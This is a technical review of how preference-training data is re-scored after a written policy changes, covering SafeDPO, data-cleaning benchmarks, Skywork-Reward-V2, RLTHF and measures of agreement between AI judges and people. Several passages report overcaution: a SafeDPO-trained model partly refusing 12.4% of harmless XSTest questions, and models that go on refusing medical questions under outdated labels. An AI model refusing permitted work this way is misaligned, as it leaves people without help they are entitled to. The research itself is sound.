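The rule follows from the rewards that Kim and colleagues assume. A safe response keeps its helpfulness reward, and an unsafe one gets a reward of minus infinity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response therefore beats an unsafe one with probability 1, whatever the helpfulness label was. The reward difference between two safe responses doesn't change, so their label stays the same. The best possible model never produces an unsafe response, so there is no point in ranking two of them.

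SafeDPO and TRACE reverse the same pairs, but when both responses violate the policy, SafeDPO drops the pair and TRACE trains against both responses. Dropping the chest pain pair avoids training the model toward a bad answer, but it discards the information that both answers are bad.

When both responses pass, the two methods keep the old order for different reasons. In SafeDPO, the label records helpfulness, which the dataset annotates separately from safety, so a safety rule can change without making the label outdated. An ordinary preference label may reflect the old rule as well as quality. A developer with separate helpfulness labels can therefore follow SafeDPO's rule with more confidence than one with only a single overall preference.

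The proof also assumes that the starting model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a safe refusal is always available. The assumption is stronger under the medical revision, because a refusal is itself a violation and a model that has always refused may give almost no probability to answers that comply with the policy.

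One of their comparisons directly tests the value of reversing pairs. A baseline called DPO-SafeBetter removes every pair whose chosen response is unsafe. SafeDPO removes such a pair only if the rejected response is also unsafe, and otherwise reverses it, so the two training sets differ only in the reversed pairs. With the same margin, 97.24% of the SafeDPO model's responses were harmless according to a separate scoring model, compared with 62.13% of the baseline's.

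Reversing pairs taught the model to avoid unsafe content, but it also made the model less helpful and too cautious. On a helpfulness scale where the starting model scores 0 and a model trained only on helpfulness labels scores 10, SafeDPO scored 4.86 and the baseline 8.82. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, SafeDPO at least partly refused 12.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 0.4% for the baseline. The safety labels came with the dataset, so the experiment tested reversal with fairly reliable verdicts rather than with those of a single AI judge applying an unfamiliar rule.

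### Removing or reversing a suspect label

The results of a data-cleaning benchmark seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods for finding unreliable preference pairs and then removing them or reversing their labels. They used four datasets: Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), UltraFeedback (54,825) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). In the main experiment, they trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset.

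LLM-Judge-R and LLM-Judge-F used GPT-4o to rate both responses from 1 to 10 on qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and detail. If the rejected response scored higher, LLM-Judge-R removed the pair and LLM-Judge-F reversed it. The API calls for all of Anthropic-HH cost about $350. VoteMaj used six public reward models to score each pair and flagged the label if more than half of them scored the rejected response higher. VoteAll flagged it only if all six did. RwGap trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and flagged the pairs where the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score was lowest.

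The table gives the average reward of the trained models' responses, measured by a reward model not used for the cleaning. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| LLM-Judge-R (remove) | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| LLM-Judge-F (reverse) | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
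| VoteMaj-R (remove) | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| VoteMaj-F (reverse) | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |

VoteMaj-R had the highest average reward on all four datasets. Reversing labels based on GPT-4o's judgment alone did worse than no cleaning on all four. Five of the detection methods had both a removing and a reversing version, and removing did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the datasets. The gap was widest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where reversing the labels that VoteMaj flagged cut the reward to about half the uncleaned score.

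A second measure gave less consistent results. GPT-4o compared each cleaned model's responses with the uncleaned model's on 200 prompts. By its count of wins and ties, LLM-Judge-F did better than LLM-Judge-R on Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2. GPT-4o also did the cleaning in both methods, so this measure is not independent of them.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that VoteMaj had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. A model learns little from two generic answers to such a prompt, whichever is preferred, so reversing the pair doesn't help. Some flagged pairs had correct labels, so reversing them introduced errors. On Anthropic-HH, the researchers found that GPT-4o often had to choose between two harmful responses and agreed with the old label about half the time.

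Only part of this carries over to a policy change. Yeh and Li were looking for errors under one general standard, so a disagreement between judge and label could easily be the judge's mistake. On a changed pair, however, a correct judge is supposed to disagree with the label. The GPT-4o judge also could not reject both responses. Separate compliance verdicts would remove pairs where both responses fail before any labels are reversed, which should eliminate one reason reversing did badly.

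The problem of poor prompts carries over, as does the warning against reversing labels on a single judge's verdict. The winning method, a vote among six reward models, is harder to reuse because ordinary reward models don't take a written policy as input. Their votes would reflect what they learned in training. The closest equivalent is a vote among several AI judges that have all been given the revised policy.

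Some evidence also favours reversing suspect labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports an experiment on two human-labelled datasets, HH-RLHF and TL;DR. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels and used it to choose which ones to reverse. DPO on the altered data improved the model more than DPO on the original data. They did not compare reversal with removal, so their result is compatible with most of Yeh and Li's.

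### How sure to be before reversing

Whether to keep, reverse or drop a pair depends partly on the probability $q$ that the reversed label would be right. If a correctly labelled pair counts as a gain of 1, a wrongly labelled pair as a loss of $k$, and a dropped pair as 0, then reversing is worth $q - k(1-q)$ on average and keeping the old label is worth $(1-q) - kq$. Reversing is therefore better than dropping when $q > k/(1+k)$, and keeping is better than dropping when $q < 1/(1+k)$.

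If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, $k$ is 1 and both thresholds are 0.5, so dropping a pair is never better than choosing the more likely label. If a wrong label does three times as much harm, the developer should reverse pairs above 0.75, keep those below 0.25 and drop the rest. A high $k$ seems sensible where a mistake could teach a model to give reckless medical advice, and a lower one where it would only make emails less polite.

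In the earlier example with GPT-4.1's error rates, the judge was right on roughly 95% of all pairs, but only about 450 of its 860 reversals were right, so $q$ was about 52%. With $k$ at 3, the developer should drop those pairs unless a TIE option or a second judge can remove enough false reversals. The developer has to measure $q$ on pairs that people have relabelled, much as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes testing a reward model trained on AI labels against a smaller human-labelled set.

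The developer can also give a doubtful pair partial weight. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model being trained gives the old order a probability $p$, their method treats the probability of seeing the old label as

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $w = 0$ gives DPO with the labels reversed. At $w = 1/2$ the expression equals 1/2 for any model, so the pair has no effect on training. Dropping a pair is therefore the midpoint between keeping and reversing it, and it suits a pair whose right label is unknown. A soft label of 0.5 instead trains the model to score the two responses equally, which suits a real tie. In re-scoring, a developer could set $w$ to $1 - q$.

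Luo and colleagues estimate $w$ from how strongly the model being trained disagrees with each label. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use similar disagreements to treat each pair as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied. They argue that filtering wastes information that corrected labels could supply, and their method won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, against 55.5% for the next best method. But a model trained under the old written policy will tend to agree with outdated labels, so its disagreements are a poor guide to which pairs the revision changed. The tied category also includes both pairs of good responses and pairs of bad ones, and its loss only discourages a large gap between the two responses. It would not train the model away from both answers in the chest pain pair.

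Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can be learned from a single label. Even if the true scores are known, and a flipped label is as likely as a correct one, the chance of misclassifying the label is at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the gap between the scores. This is about 12% for a gap of 2 and 50% for two equally good responses. A judge re-scoring the pair has more evidence, because it also reads the responses and the revised policy. But the limit is a reason not to expect even a well-designed training loss to replace the judge.

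### What a wrong decision costs

A wrong reversal makes the training data contradict the revised policy. For example, if the judge wrongly reverses a pair in which a careful medical answer beat a reckless one, the model learns to prefer the reckless one. Because of how DPO weights pairs, a wrong reversal also has a large influence at the start of training when it targets something the model already does well.

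A wrong removal does less harm per pair, but the losses are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs concern medicine, and in 400 of those the old chosen response is a refusal. If the developer drops all 400, medical pairs fall from 5% of the data to about 1%. The model no longer learns from outdated refusals, but it has few examples of the new rule and may keep refusing. DPO-SafeBetter's low harmless rate suggests that removal alone can have little effect.

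Removing more pairs can also hurt overall results. When Yeh and Li used RwGap on UltraFeedback, average reward fell from 4.109 without cleaning to 3.992 with 10% of the pairs removed and 3.731 with 40% removed. On HelpSteer2, reward was higher after removing 40% than after removing 10%, so no single fraction suits every dataset. Before training, a developer can check what share of each topic's pairs sorting removed. If a topic has lost most of its pairs, having people relabel some of the dropped ones will probably help more than having them relabel a random sample of the rest.

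## Open preference datasets that have been re-scored

Developers have been correcting the labels in public preference datasets since 2023, sometimes across tens of millions of pairs. In nearly all of this work, they keep the same standard for a good answer and look for labels that don't meet it, whereas a revised written policy changes the standard.

Evidence from repairs therefore only partly applies to policy changes. In a repair, most of the old labels are right, so a scorer that often agrees with them is probably good, and a reward model trained on similar data can help find the mistakes. Neither holds for changed pairs. Repairs still provide evidence about how well an AI judge does without human help and whether reversed pairs are worth training on.

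### UltraFeedback and its later versions

An AI judge, GPT-4, produced the original labels in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The dataset has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. GPT-4 read the four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for each rating. In separate requests, one per response, it also wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

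The team behind Zephyr, an open chat model, converted these scores into the pairs that DPO needs. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they took the response with the highest overall score as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected.

When staff at Argilla, which makes data annotation tools, sorted the examples by score, they found that some responses had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. The company traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. For its own version of the dataset, it replaced the overall score with the average of the four ratings, which changed the chosen response in about half of the cases.

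The faulty examples were only about 3% of the dataset, so most of that change must have come from the new formula. When several of the four responses are good, a small change in how scores are combined can easily change which one ranks first. Argilla only recombined ratings that Cui and colleagues had stored, and didn't ask GPT-4 to judge anything again.

Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, using Zephyr's recipe. Notus won 91.42% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, against 90.60% for Zephyr. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, it scored 7.30 against Zephyr's 7.34. The scores barely changed even though half of the chosen responses did. General benchmarks are therefore a poor way to check whether re-scoring had its intended effect, and a developer who revises a medical rule, for example, needs to test medical answers.

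Stored ratings are useful when a revision only changes how much each quality counts. If a revised policy put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, a developer could recalculate every UltraFeedback label with very little compute. A judge would have to read the pairs again to apply a new rule about when to refuse medical questions, because none of the four rated qualities covers that.

Argilla's later versions, listed in Hugging Face's *Preference Datasets for DPO*, removed prompts that overlapped with the TruthfulQA benchmark and kept all the rejected responses instead of one. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2025) relabelled the old pairs with PairRM, a small ranking model, so that they would have the same annotator as a newly generated set. In a tutorial, Argilla also ran an AI judge over a different dataset, whose makers had assumed that answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 were always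 better. All these projects kept the old responses, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generated new ones for the same prompts.

### UltraMix and the meaning of disagreement

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many labels are wrong in five open preference datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, TuluDPO, ORPO and Code-Preference-Pairs. They scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In the first four datasets, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the code dataset, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation.

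The other 20 to 30% may include the reward model's errors as well as labelling errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that FsfairX picked the response people had preferred in only 63.1% of cases on PPE Preference, a benchmark of about 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Human votes are noisy, so even a perfect reward model would score well below 100%, but a reward model with this accuracy still can't establish that a quarter of a dataset is wrong. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the labels were arbitrary or that the two responses were nearly identical. They got similar results with a second reward model, which is reassuring only if the two models don't have the same biases.

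The researchers sensibly treated the disagreement as one signal among several. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label each prompt by task type, difficulty and quality. They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five sources, keeping pairs with well-written prompts, useful task types and reward scores that supported the label, and removing redundant pairs. Filtering on only prompt quality or only reward scores did not work well enough.

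UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five original datasets, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Training a Llama 3.1 8B model on TuluDPO raised its average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, while training it on UltraFeedback raised the average to 51.4.

After a change of standard, this kind of filter would probably drop the painkiller pair instead of reversing its label, because a general reward model would score the informative answer higher, contrary to the old label.

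### How Skywork re-scored 40 million pairs

The largest re-scoring effort so far produced the data for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a set of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The team considered generating new responses to the old prompts but found this too expensive at the scale it wanted.

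The work began with about a million pairs and eight rounds of labelling. Language models first described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a user would want, and a short guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators checked and edited the descriptions, then chose the better response. They could use search engines and language models but could not leave the decision to a model. Fewer than 20 people did this over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The team calls these labels gold and those from AI judges silver.

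Each round had three steps.

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, a search program fetched similar pairs from the unlabelled pool, and it fetched more where the reward model had done badly. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct label, the program fetched eight pairs when $p \le 0.5$ and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, when $p$ was higher. A gold pair with $p = 0.6$ therefore brought in four new pairs, and one with $p = 0.9$ brought in one.
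3. Several language models judged the fetched pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels, as worked examples. The team combined repeated verdicts from each model and then combined the models.

The team used no further human labels for the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The best reward model from the earlier rounds scored each pair, and if it gave the existing label a probability above 0.5, the team left the pair unchanged. Otherwise, the AI judges decided the label, again with gold examples in the prompt. As a second check, the team trained a separate reward model on gold labels only. A pair passed this check if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model. The team kept 26 million pairs.

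That left 14 million discarded pairs, and the team tried reversing them. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks when trained on the 26 million kept pairs, and 88.6 when reversed pairs from the discards were added. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had already tried reversing the labels on the 10% of pairs with the weakest preference signal, which made the reward model learn faster.

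People who checked samples of the filter's decisions agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. When two of the team's older reward models made the decisions together, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversals. The full Skywork filter's reversals are well above the 75% threshold from the earlier calculation, while the older models' reversals are below it. The team cautions that it didn't rigorously verify the reversed pool as a whole.

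### Human labels, AI labels and scale

In an earlier version of the project with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set produced almost no gain. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that collection, beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Pooling the popular open datasets without curation gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

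AI judges working without human examples also added little. In the first round, filtering with them alone raised the benchmark average by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Adding similar gold pairs to the judges' prompts raised the average by 0.9 points over plain AI filtering. That gain is smaller than the one from human curation, but the method is much cheaper to extend.

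The quality of the human labels depended on what the annotators could see and use. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. Showing them the description and guideline for each pair raised it to 72.1, and letting them use search engines and language models under the full protocol raised it to 74.2. A developer who collects new human labels after a policy revision should expect a similar pattern, because people who see only the two responses would have to guess at the new rule.

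The most useful comparison for re-scoring repeats the process with and without human guidance. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the pairs accumulated up to each point.

| Stage | Original labels | Human-guided: filtered | Human-guided: filtered and reversed | AI only: filtered | AI only: filtered and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
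| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

By round 8, reversing the rejected labels added four points with human guidance and 0.3 points without it. In the AI-only version, reversal lowered the score at seven of the nine stages. This helps explain why Yeh and Li found that reversing labels on GPT-4o's verdict alone did worse than no cleaning, while the Skywork team found reversal so useful. The Skywork verdicts were probably right much more often than GPT-4o's.

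The improvement carried over to language model training. The team used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 3.1 8B model with different reward models and averaged its scores on four chat benchmarks. It scored 40.9 when trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model and 34.4 with the better of two earlier Skywork reward models.

Some of this pipeline would work well after a policy change. The gold examples could be old pairs that people have relabelled under the revised written policy, so a judge reading the painkiller pair would see how people had labelled other medical pairs under the new rule. When the team re-annotated its gold pairs, AI judges alone agreed with the human labels on 75% of objective questions and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%.

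The consistency checks would need rebuilding, because a reward model trained under the old rule would give an outdated refusal label a high probability, and the pair would stay in the dataset without any judge reading it. The developer would first have to train new reward models on labels made under the revised policy, or send the judge every pair the revision might affect.

The team also mentions an early experiment in which reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting. It did not pursue the experiment or publish numbers for it. An incomplete re-scoring would produce the same kind of mix, with some medical pairs favouring refusals and others favouring answers.

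### What happened when GPT-4o relabelled HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, is harder to repair. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that its paired responses are much more alike than UltraFeedback's. Its labels may also be noisier to begin with. When the researchers reversed labels at random, reward models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards 50:50 predictions sooner than those trained on most of the other datasets.

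In the same experiments, the accuracy of the reward models hardly changed until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. This may not apply to outdated labels, because the experiments reversed labels at random, and random errors tend to cancel out, while outdated labels on the same topic are all wrong in the same direction.

*RLTHF*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, reports quantitative results from fully relabelling HH-RLHF and the summary dataset TL;DR. GPT-4o labelled the pairs using a task description, a list of principles and a few examples. The researchers trained models with DPO on these labels and on three alternatives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before DPO.

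| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate (%) | TL;DR win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on pairs it probably got wrong | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Reference human labels on all pairs | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The human labels in the middle two rows covered only 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR. In the third row, a reward model trained partly on those labels relabelled the whole dataset before DPO.

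GPT-4o's labels worked almost as well as human labels on TL;DR summaries, but training on them did not improve the model on HH-RLHF, where its win rate was 49.2%. This was hard to predict from GPT-4o's baseline accuracy, which was only four points lower on HH-RLHF (74.7%) than on TL;DR (78.8%), while the win rate was ten points lower. A developer who has measured a judge's accuracy still needs a small training run to find out whether its labels will improve the model.

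The third row beat the reference labels, but the comparison has a weakness. The reference was the altered label set described earlier, in which a reward model chose some human labels to reverse, and such labels are presumably easier for another reward model to reproduce. The standard stayed the same, so HH-RLHF's problem here was an unreliable judge rather than outdated rules.

### Scoring UltraFeedback for safety

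*Helpful or Safe?* (ICML 2026) comes closer to a change of standard. It re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs in three ways. Two general reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM-8B, agreed with the existing labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, respectively. ArmoRM's separate safety score, trained on safety labels from the BeaverTails dataset, agreed on only 45.2%.

The paper interprets UltraFeedback's labels as encoding a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal notion of quality. This is surely true in some form, since Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate four qualities and safety wasn't one of them. But the ratings therefore had no separate safety score to lose when the Zephyr team or Argilla reduced them to a single label, so the trade-off can't have arisen mainly at that step, contrary to what the paper's framing suggests.

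The 45.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It is 226 pairs out of 500, and chance would give 250 on average. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small. A safety scorer should be close to chance on most of these pairs, because Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations. Djuhera and colleagues classified 49% of UltraFeedback's prompts as requests for information. If a user asks for a summary of a novel, both answers are normally safe, so a safety scorer has little basis for choosing between them.

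If the safety scorer's choices are random where safety isn't at stake and opposite to the label where it is, real conflicts in about 10% of pairs would be enough to produce 45.2% agreement. The same figure could also arise without any conflict of values if the safety scorer rates short or cautious answers slightly higher and GPT-4 rated long, detailed ones higher. The two would then disagree slightly more than half the time even on summaries of novels.

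Two of the three scores come from the same ArmoRM model, which supports the paper's reading because differences in size or general ability can't explain the gap between 74.6% and 45.2%. The two outputs differ in what they were trained to reward. But neither takes a written policy as input, and the safety score can't show when safety is irrelevant to a pair. If a developer had reversed every label the safety score contradicted, 274 of the 500 pairs would have changed, probably including many with nothing unsafe in them.

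*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares reward models that were each trained on one popular open dataset. The worst by far was trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness and red-teaming pairs, in which people tried to provoke bad answers. It agreed with only 41.9% of the roughly 16,000 human votes in PPE Preference, and a result that far below 50% is very unlikely to be chance. Labels made under a harmlessness standard therefore predicted general human preferences worse than random guessing would, which is a good reason not to mix labels from two standards without checking. However, as with the ArmoRM safety score, a simple preference for short or evasive answers might explain much of the result.

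A better test would have one AI judge re-score the same 500 pairs under two written policies, one that puts helpfulness first and one that puts safety first. The judge could answer TIE. If its verdict on a pair changed more often between the two policies than between two identical runs, the label probably depends on a choice of values. There should be few enough of these pairs for people to check by hand.

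## How well AI judges agree with fresh human labels

A developer tests an AI judge by having people label some of the old pairs under the revised written policy, then comparing the judge's labels with these fresh human labels. The measured agreement depends heavily on which pairs people label and which figure the developer reports.

### Raw agreement, kappa and the human ceiling

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. It depends on how common each label is. If 90% of responses comply with a rule, a judge that marks every response as compliant agrees with an accurate person 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

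$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement the judge and the person would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall mix. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In the example, $p_e$ is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how high a judge can score. If two people each label 90% of pairs correctly and make independent mistakes, they agree on 82% of pairs. A perfect judge would agree with either of them 90% of the time, and with the majority of three such people 97% of the time. A judge can therefore exceed the rate at which people agree with one another, and a judge that matches that rate is about as accurate as one person. On the same assumptions, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that each was right about 84% of the time.

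Recent studies have measured how closely people agree when they apply written rules. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six annotators checked responses against a rubric. They agreed with the AI judge on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71) and with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers independently applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and agreed with a kappa of 0.813.

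An AI judge can have nearly the same kappa with a person as two people have with each other, yet often miss the labels those two people agree on. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert and an AI judge used the same codebook to label whether a model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced a claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between two people. When both people gave the same label, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into two raised that to 85.2%, so the judge mostly failed on the finer distinctions.

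### What the headline figure hides after an edit

Suppose a revision changes the correct label of 800 pairs out of 10,000, and there are no both-violate pairs. A developer who leaves every old label alone is right on 92% of pairs. An AI judge that is right on 95% of the unchanged pairs and 60% of the changed pairs gives these results:

| | Old label still correct | Changed pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
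| Judge keeps the old label | 8,740 | 320 | 9,060 |
| Judge reverses the pair | 460 | 480 | 940 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The judge is right on 9,220 pairs, or 92.2%. It corrected 480 wrong labels but also reversed 460 correct ones, so only 51% of its reversals are right. This is well below the 75% threshold calculated earlier for serious mistakes.

The developer therefore needs to report both the judge's accuracy on changed pairs (60% here) and the share of its reversals that are right (51%). Raising accuracy on unchanged pairs from 95% to 99% would make 84% of reversals right, but the judge would still miss 320 changed pairs. Raising accuracy on changed pairs from 60% to 90% instead would reduce the misses to 80, but only 61% of reversals would be right.

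Kappa helps only if the developer calculates it on the decision to keep or reverse each pair, where it is 0.51 for the judge and 0 for leaving every label alone. If the developer instead calculates it on the labels "A is better" and "B is better", with the responses in random order, kappa is 0.844 for the judge and 0.840 for leaving every label alone. The random order makes the two labels equally common, so chance agreement is 0.5.

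Overall agreement also does not show the direction of the errors. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an AI judge relabelled a hate-speech dataset and matched 86.4% of its existing human labels. It changed 748 labels from non-hate to hate and only 270 the other way. A filter trained on the judge's labels would probably be stricter than one trained on the human labels, even though nobody had revised the standard.

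### Choosing which pairs people label

A random sample is a poor way to measure accuracy on changed pairs. If people label 500 of the 10,000 pairs at random, they will find only about 40 changed ones. An observed accuracy of 60% on 40 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

The developer can instead sample by the judge's verdict, for example by having people label 250 of the 940 pairs the judge reversed and 250 of the 9,060 it didn't. This gives a much better estimate of how many reversals are right. It does little to improve the estimate of the judge's accuracy on changed pairs, because that also depends on how many pairs the judge should have reversed but didn't. People would find only about nine of these among the 250 unreversed pairs, and each would represent about 36 pairs in the full dataset.

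People can find more missed pairs by labeling only pairs that concern the subject of the changed rule. Suppose there are 2,000 such pairs, including all 800 changed pairs. With the same error rates as before, the judge keeps the old label on 1,460 of the 2,000. If people label 250 of those, they will find about 55 missed pairs instead of nine.

| How the developer chooses 500 pairs | Margin on share of reversals that are right | Margin on accuracy for changed pairs |
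|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 points | 15 points |
| 250 reversals and 250 kept pairs | 6 points | 16 points |
| 250 reversals and 250 kept pairs on the rule's subject | 6 points | 6 points |

The last row depends on the subject filter catching every changed pair. A revision to a rule about tone or honesty could affect pairs on any subject, in which case a subject filter would not work.

With either kind of targeted sample, the developer has to weight the results by each group's share of the dataset before quoting an overall figure. In the second plan, the judge would be right on about 74% of the 500 sampled pairs, even though it is right on 92.2% of the dataset.

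Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, applied this kind of sampling to OpenOrca, a public training dataset of 4,233,923 examples. An AI judge read each example five times, marking each time whether the response delivered what the prompt asked for. The researchers hand-labelled 150 examples that all five runs had marked compliant, 150 that all five had marked noncompliant, and 150 with split votes. On the 300 unanimous examples, raw agreement was 92.0% and kappa was 0.840. Weighting the results to the dataset's real proportions raised agreement to 97.2% and lowered kappa to 0.439.

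The noncompliant label was right for 86.7% of the examples checked, but four of the 150 examples marked compliant were noncompliant. Because about four million examples were marked compliant, even this error rate of under 3% implies that the judge's unanimous label caught only 30.4% of the noncompliant examples. Glass and Miron consider four cases too few to support a conclusion. The uncertainty from those four cases alone gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 53% for the share caught.

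### What a crowd prefers and what a written policy requires

Fresh human labels have to follow the revised written policy, even when the labeller would prefer the other response. Someone who thinks chatbots should stay out of medicine may sincerely prefer the refusal in the painkiller pair. That preference is legitimate, but labelling the refusal as better would be wrong under the revised medical rule.

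OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared an AI judge's rankings under a written policy with the preferences of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is open to dispute, ranked four completions per prompt by personal preference, and explained their choices. Three of the completions reflected different opinions on how best to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. The researchers then built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks the same four completions by how well they follow the Model Spec. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average.

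Agreement between the AI judges and fresh human labels was high for the principles on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The participants judged responses without reviewing the Model Spec, so the 80% doesn't measure how accurately the ranker applied it. A gap on political content could mean that people dislike what the Model Spec requires, or that the ranker applied it incorrectly. Agreement is also ambiguous, because a ranker that predicted the most popular answer without using the Model Spec might have scored well too. OpenAI cautions that the ranker's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influences how it interprets the Model Spec.

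Only people who know what the text is supposed to mean can tell these explanations apart. OpenAI had such people for internal review, but they could not have ranked the hundreds of thousands of responses the project needed. The company also used the disagreements to look for improvements to the Model Spec. In one automated procedure, it had a reasoning model propose edits and used the ranker to test which ones brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. A developer who is re-scoring pairs has already settled the policy, so a judge that contradicts popular preference may be applying that policy correctly.

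*SpecEval* describes a case where preference and policy conflict. A Model Spec clause on imminent harm asks for a disclaimer and generic, common-knowledge advice. AI judges marked several models as non-compliant because they explained how to perform CPR. Most people would presumably prefer an answer that helps save a life. The researchers blame the clause's narrow wording, and the remedy is for the developer to rewrite it. If labellers silently follow their own preference instead of the clause, the developer may never notice the problem.

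People hired to apply a policy can also drift towards judging by preference. *PAM* (2025), a project to train moderation filters, gave its written policies and scoring rubrics to annotators experienced in evaluating language models. In a pilot of 20 examples, the annotators tended to confuse a response's general quality with its compliance, and they marked responses down for faults in the prompt. A practice round is therefore worth running before collecting labels to test a judge.

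Written criteria can also come from the crowd. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank completions, rate criteria for a good answer, and add criteria of their own. Cleaning left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers made a full version with all of these criteria and a short one with up to four compatible criteria per prompt.

The researchers then tested whether these criteria could predict rankings of new completions. 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked three completions for each of up to 20 prompts. One completion was the crowd's earlier favourite, another was a rewrite guided by the criteria, and the third was a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity. The completion that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into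 one order per prompt, scores from the full criteria matched 75% of the comparisons in that order, and scores from the short version matched 76%.

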